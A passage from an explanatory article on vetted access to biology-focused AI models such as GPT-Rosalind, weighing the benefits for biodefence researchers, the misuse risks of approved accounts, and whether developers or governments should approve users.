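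OpenAI has reduced some of these barriers. It offers a workspace to qualified organisations that lack an enterprise account, and free places to eligible academic laboratories. Its Rosalind Biodefense programme, which sponsors developers of defences against biological threats, accepts applications from any country. These measures help with cost and paperwork, but a small laboratory still has to persuade OpenAI that its research and security are good enough.

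### The case for giving vetted users more

OpenAI justifies a separate model by arguing that people who defend against biological threats need better tools than people who might cause them. A developer that set one boundary for everybody would have to refuse vaccine researchers some of the help it wanted to keep from attackers. Vetting lets the developer give researchers that help without offering it to the public.

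In one example from OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, Fourth Eon Biosecurity planned to test GPT-Rosalind in a system that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, including new designs. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to speed up the development of epidemic vaccines. In both cases, a refusal could slow work that protects many people.

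So far, these examples are mostly plans. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for instance, intends to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up the screening of altered enzymes. Heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* cautions that nobody yet knows whether better test scores will shorten drug development. Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 reportedly differ only in their boundaries, so a useful trial would give similar research teams one model or the other and compare how much work they completed.

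GPT-Rosalind-6 did not give defenders a head start in time, although developers often describe trusted access that way. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and GPT-Rosalind-6 eight weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 18 days after that. Approved users benefited because the model would answer more of their questions, and the value of that depends on how often the general model obstructs defensive work.

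Vetting also makes each approved account more valuable to an attacker. A hostile employee at an approved company, or someone with a stolen login, could ask about much more than the project OpenAI reviewed. Approved organisations must limit access and report misuse, which reduces this danger. OpenAI can also monitor for activity that doesn't fit the purpose it approved. But in dual-use research, preparation for an attack may look much like the approved work until late.

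### Who should approve users

OpenAI writes the criteria, judges the applications and earns money from the customers it approves, so it has a commercial reason to accept large customers, even though serious misuse would damage the company. A rejected applicant can follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact OpenAI's support staff, but the public guidance doesn't mention an independent appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed such an appeal for scientists who disagree with the classification of their virus data.

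Governments have also begun to influence who may use a model, so far over cybersecurity. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI complied but said that government approval shouldn't become the "long-term default". At the time, the company was running its own approval system for biology.

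Earlier in June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos. Offering two models is another way to give users different levels of access. Within days, President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both models, and the company took them offline for everyone, including Americans.

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. Officials had reason to worry about Mythos, since Anthropic had warned that it was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, but they needed evidence about Fable itself to justify restricting it.

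A government can weigh risks to people who will never be OpenAI's customers, and courts or elections can hold it to account. But it can also act hastily. In June, the administration set up a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it was still working out the details when it intervened over Sol. OpenAI has the account records and technical staff needed to check users every day. It would make sense for a public body to set the criteria and hear appeals, and the developer to carry out the checks. A rejected laboratory could then appeal to someone with no financial interest in the decision.
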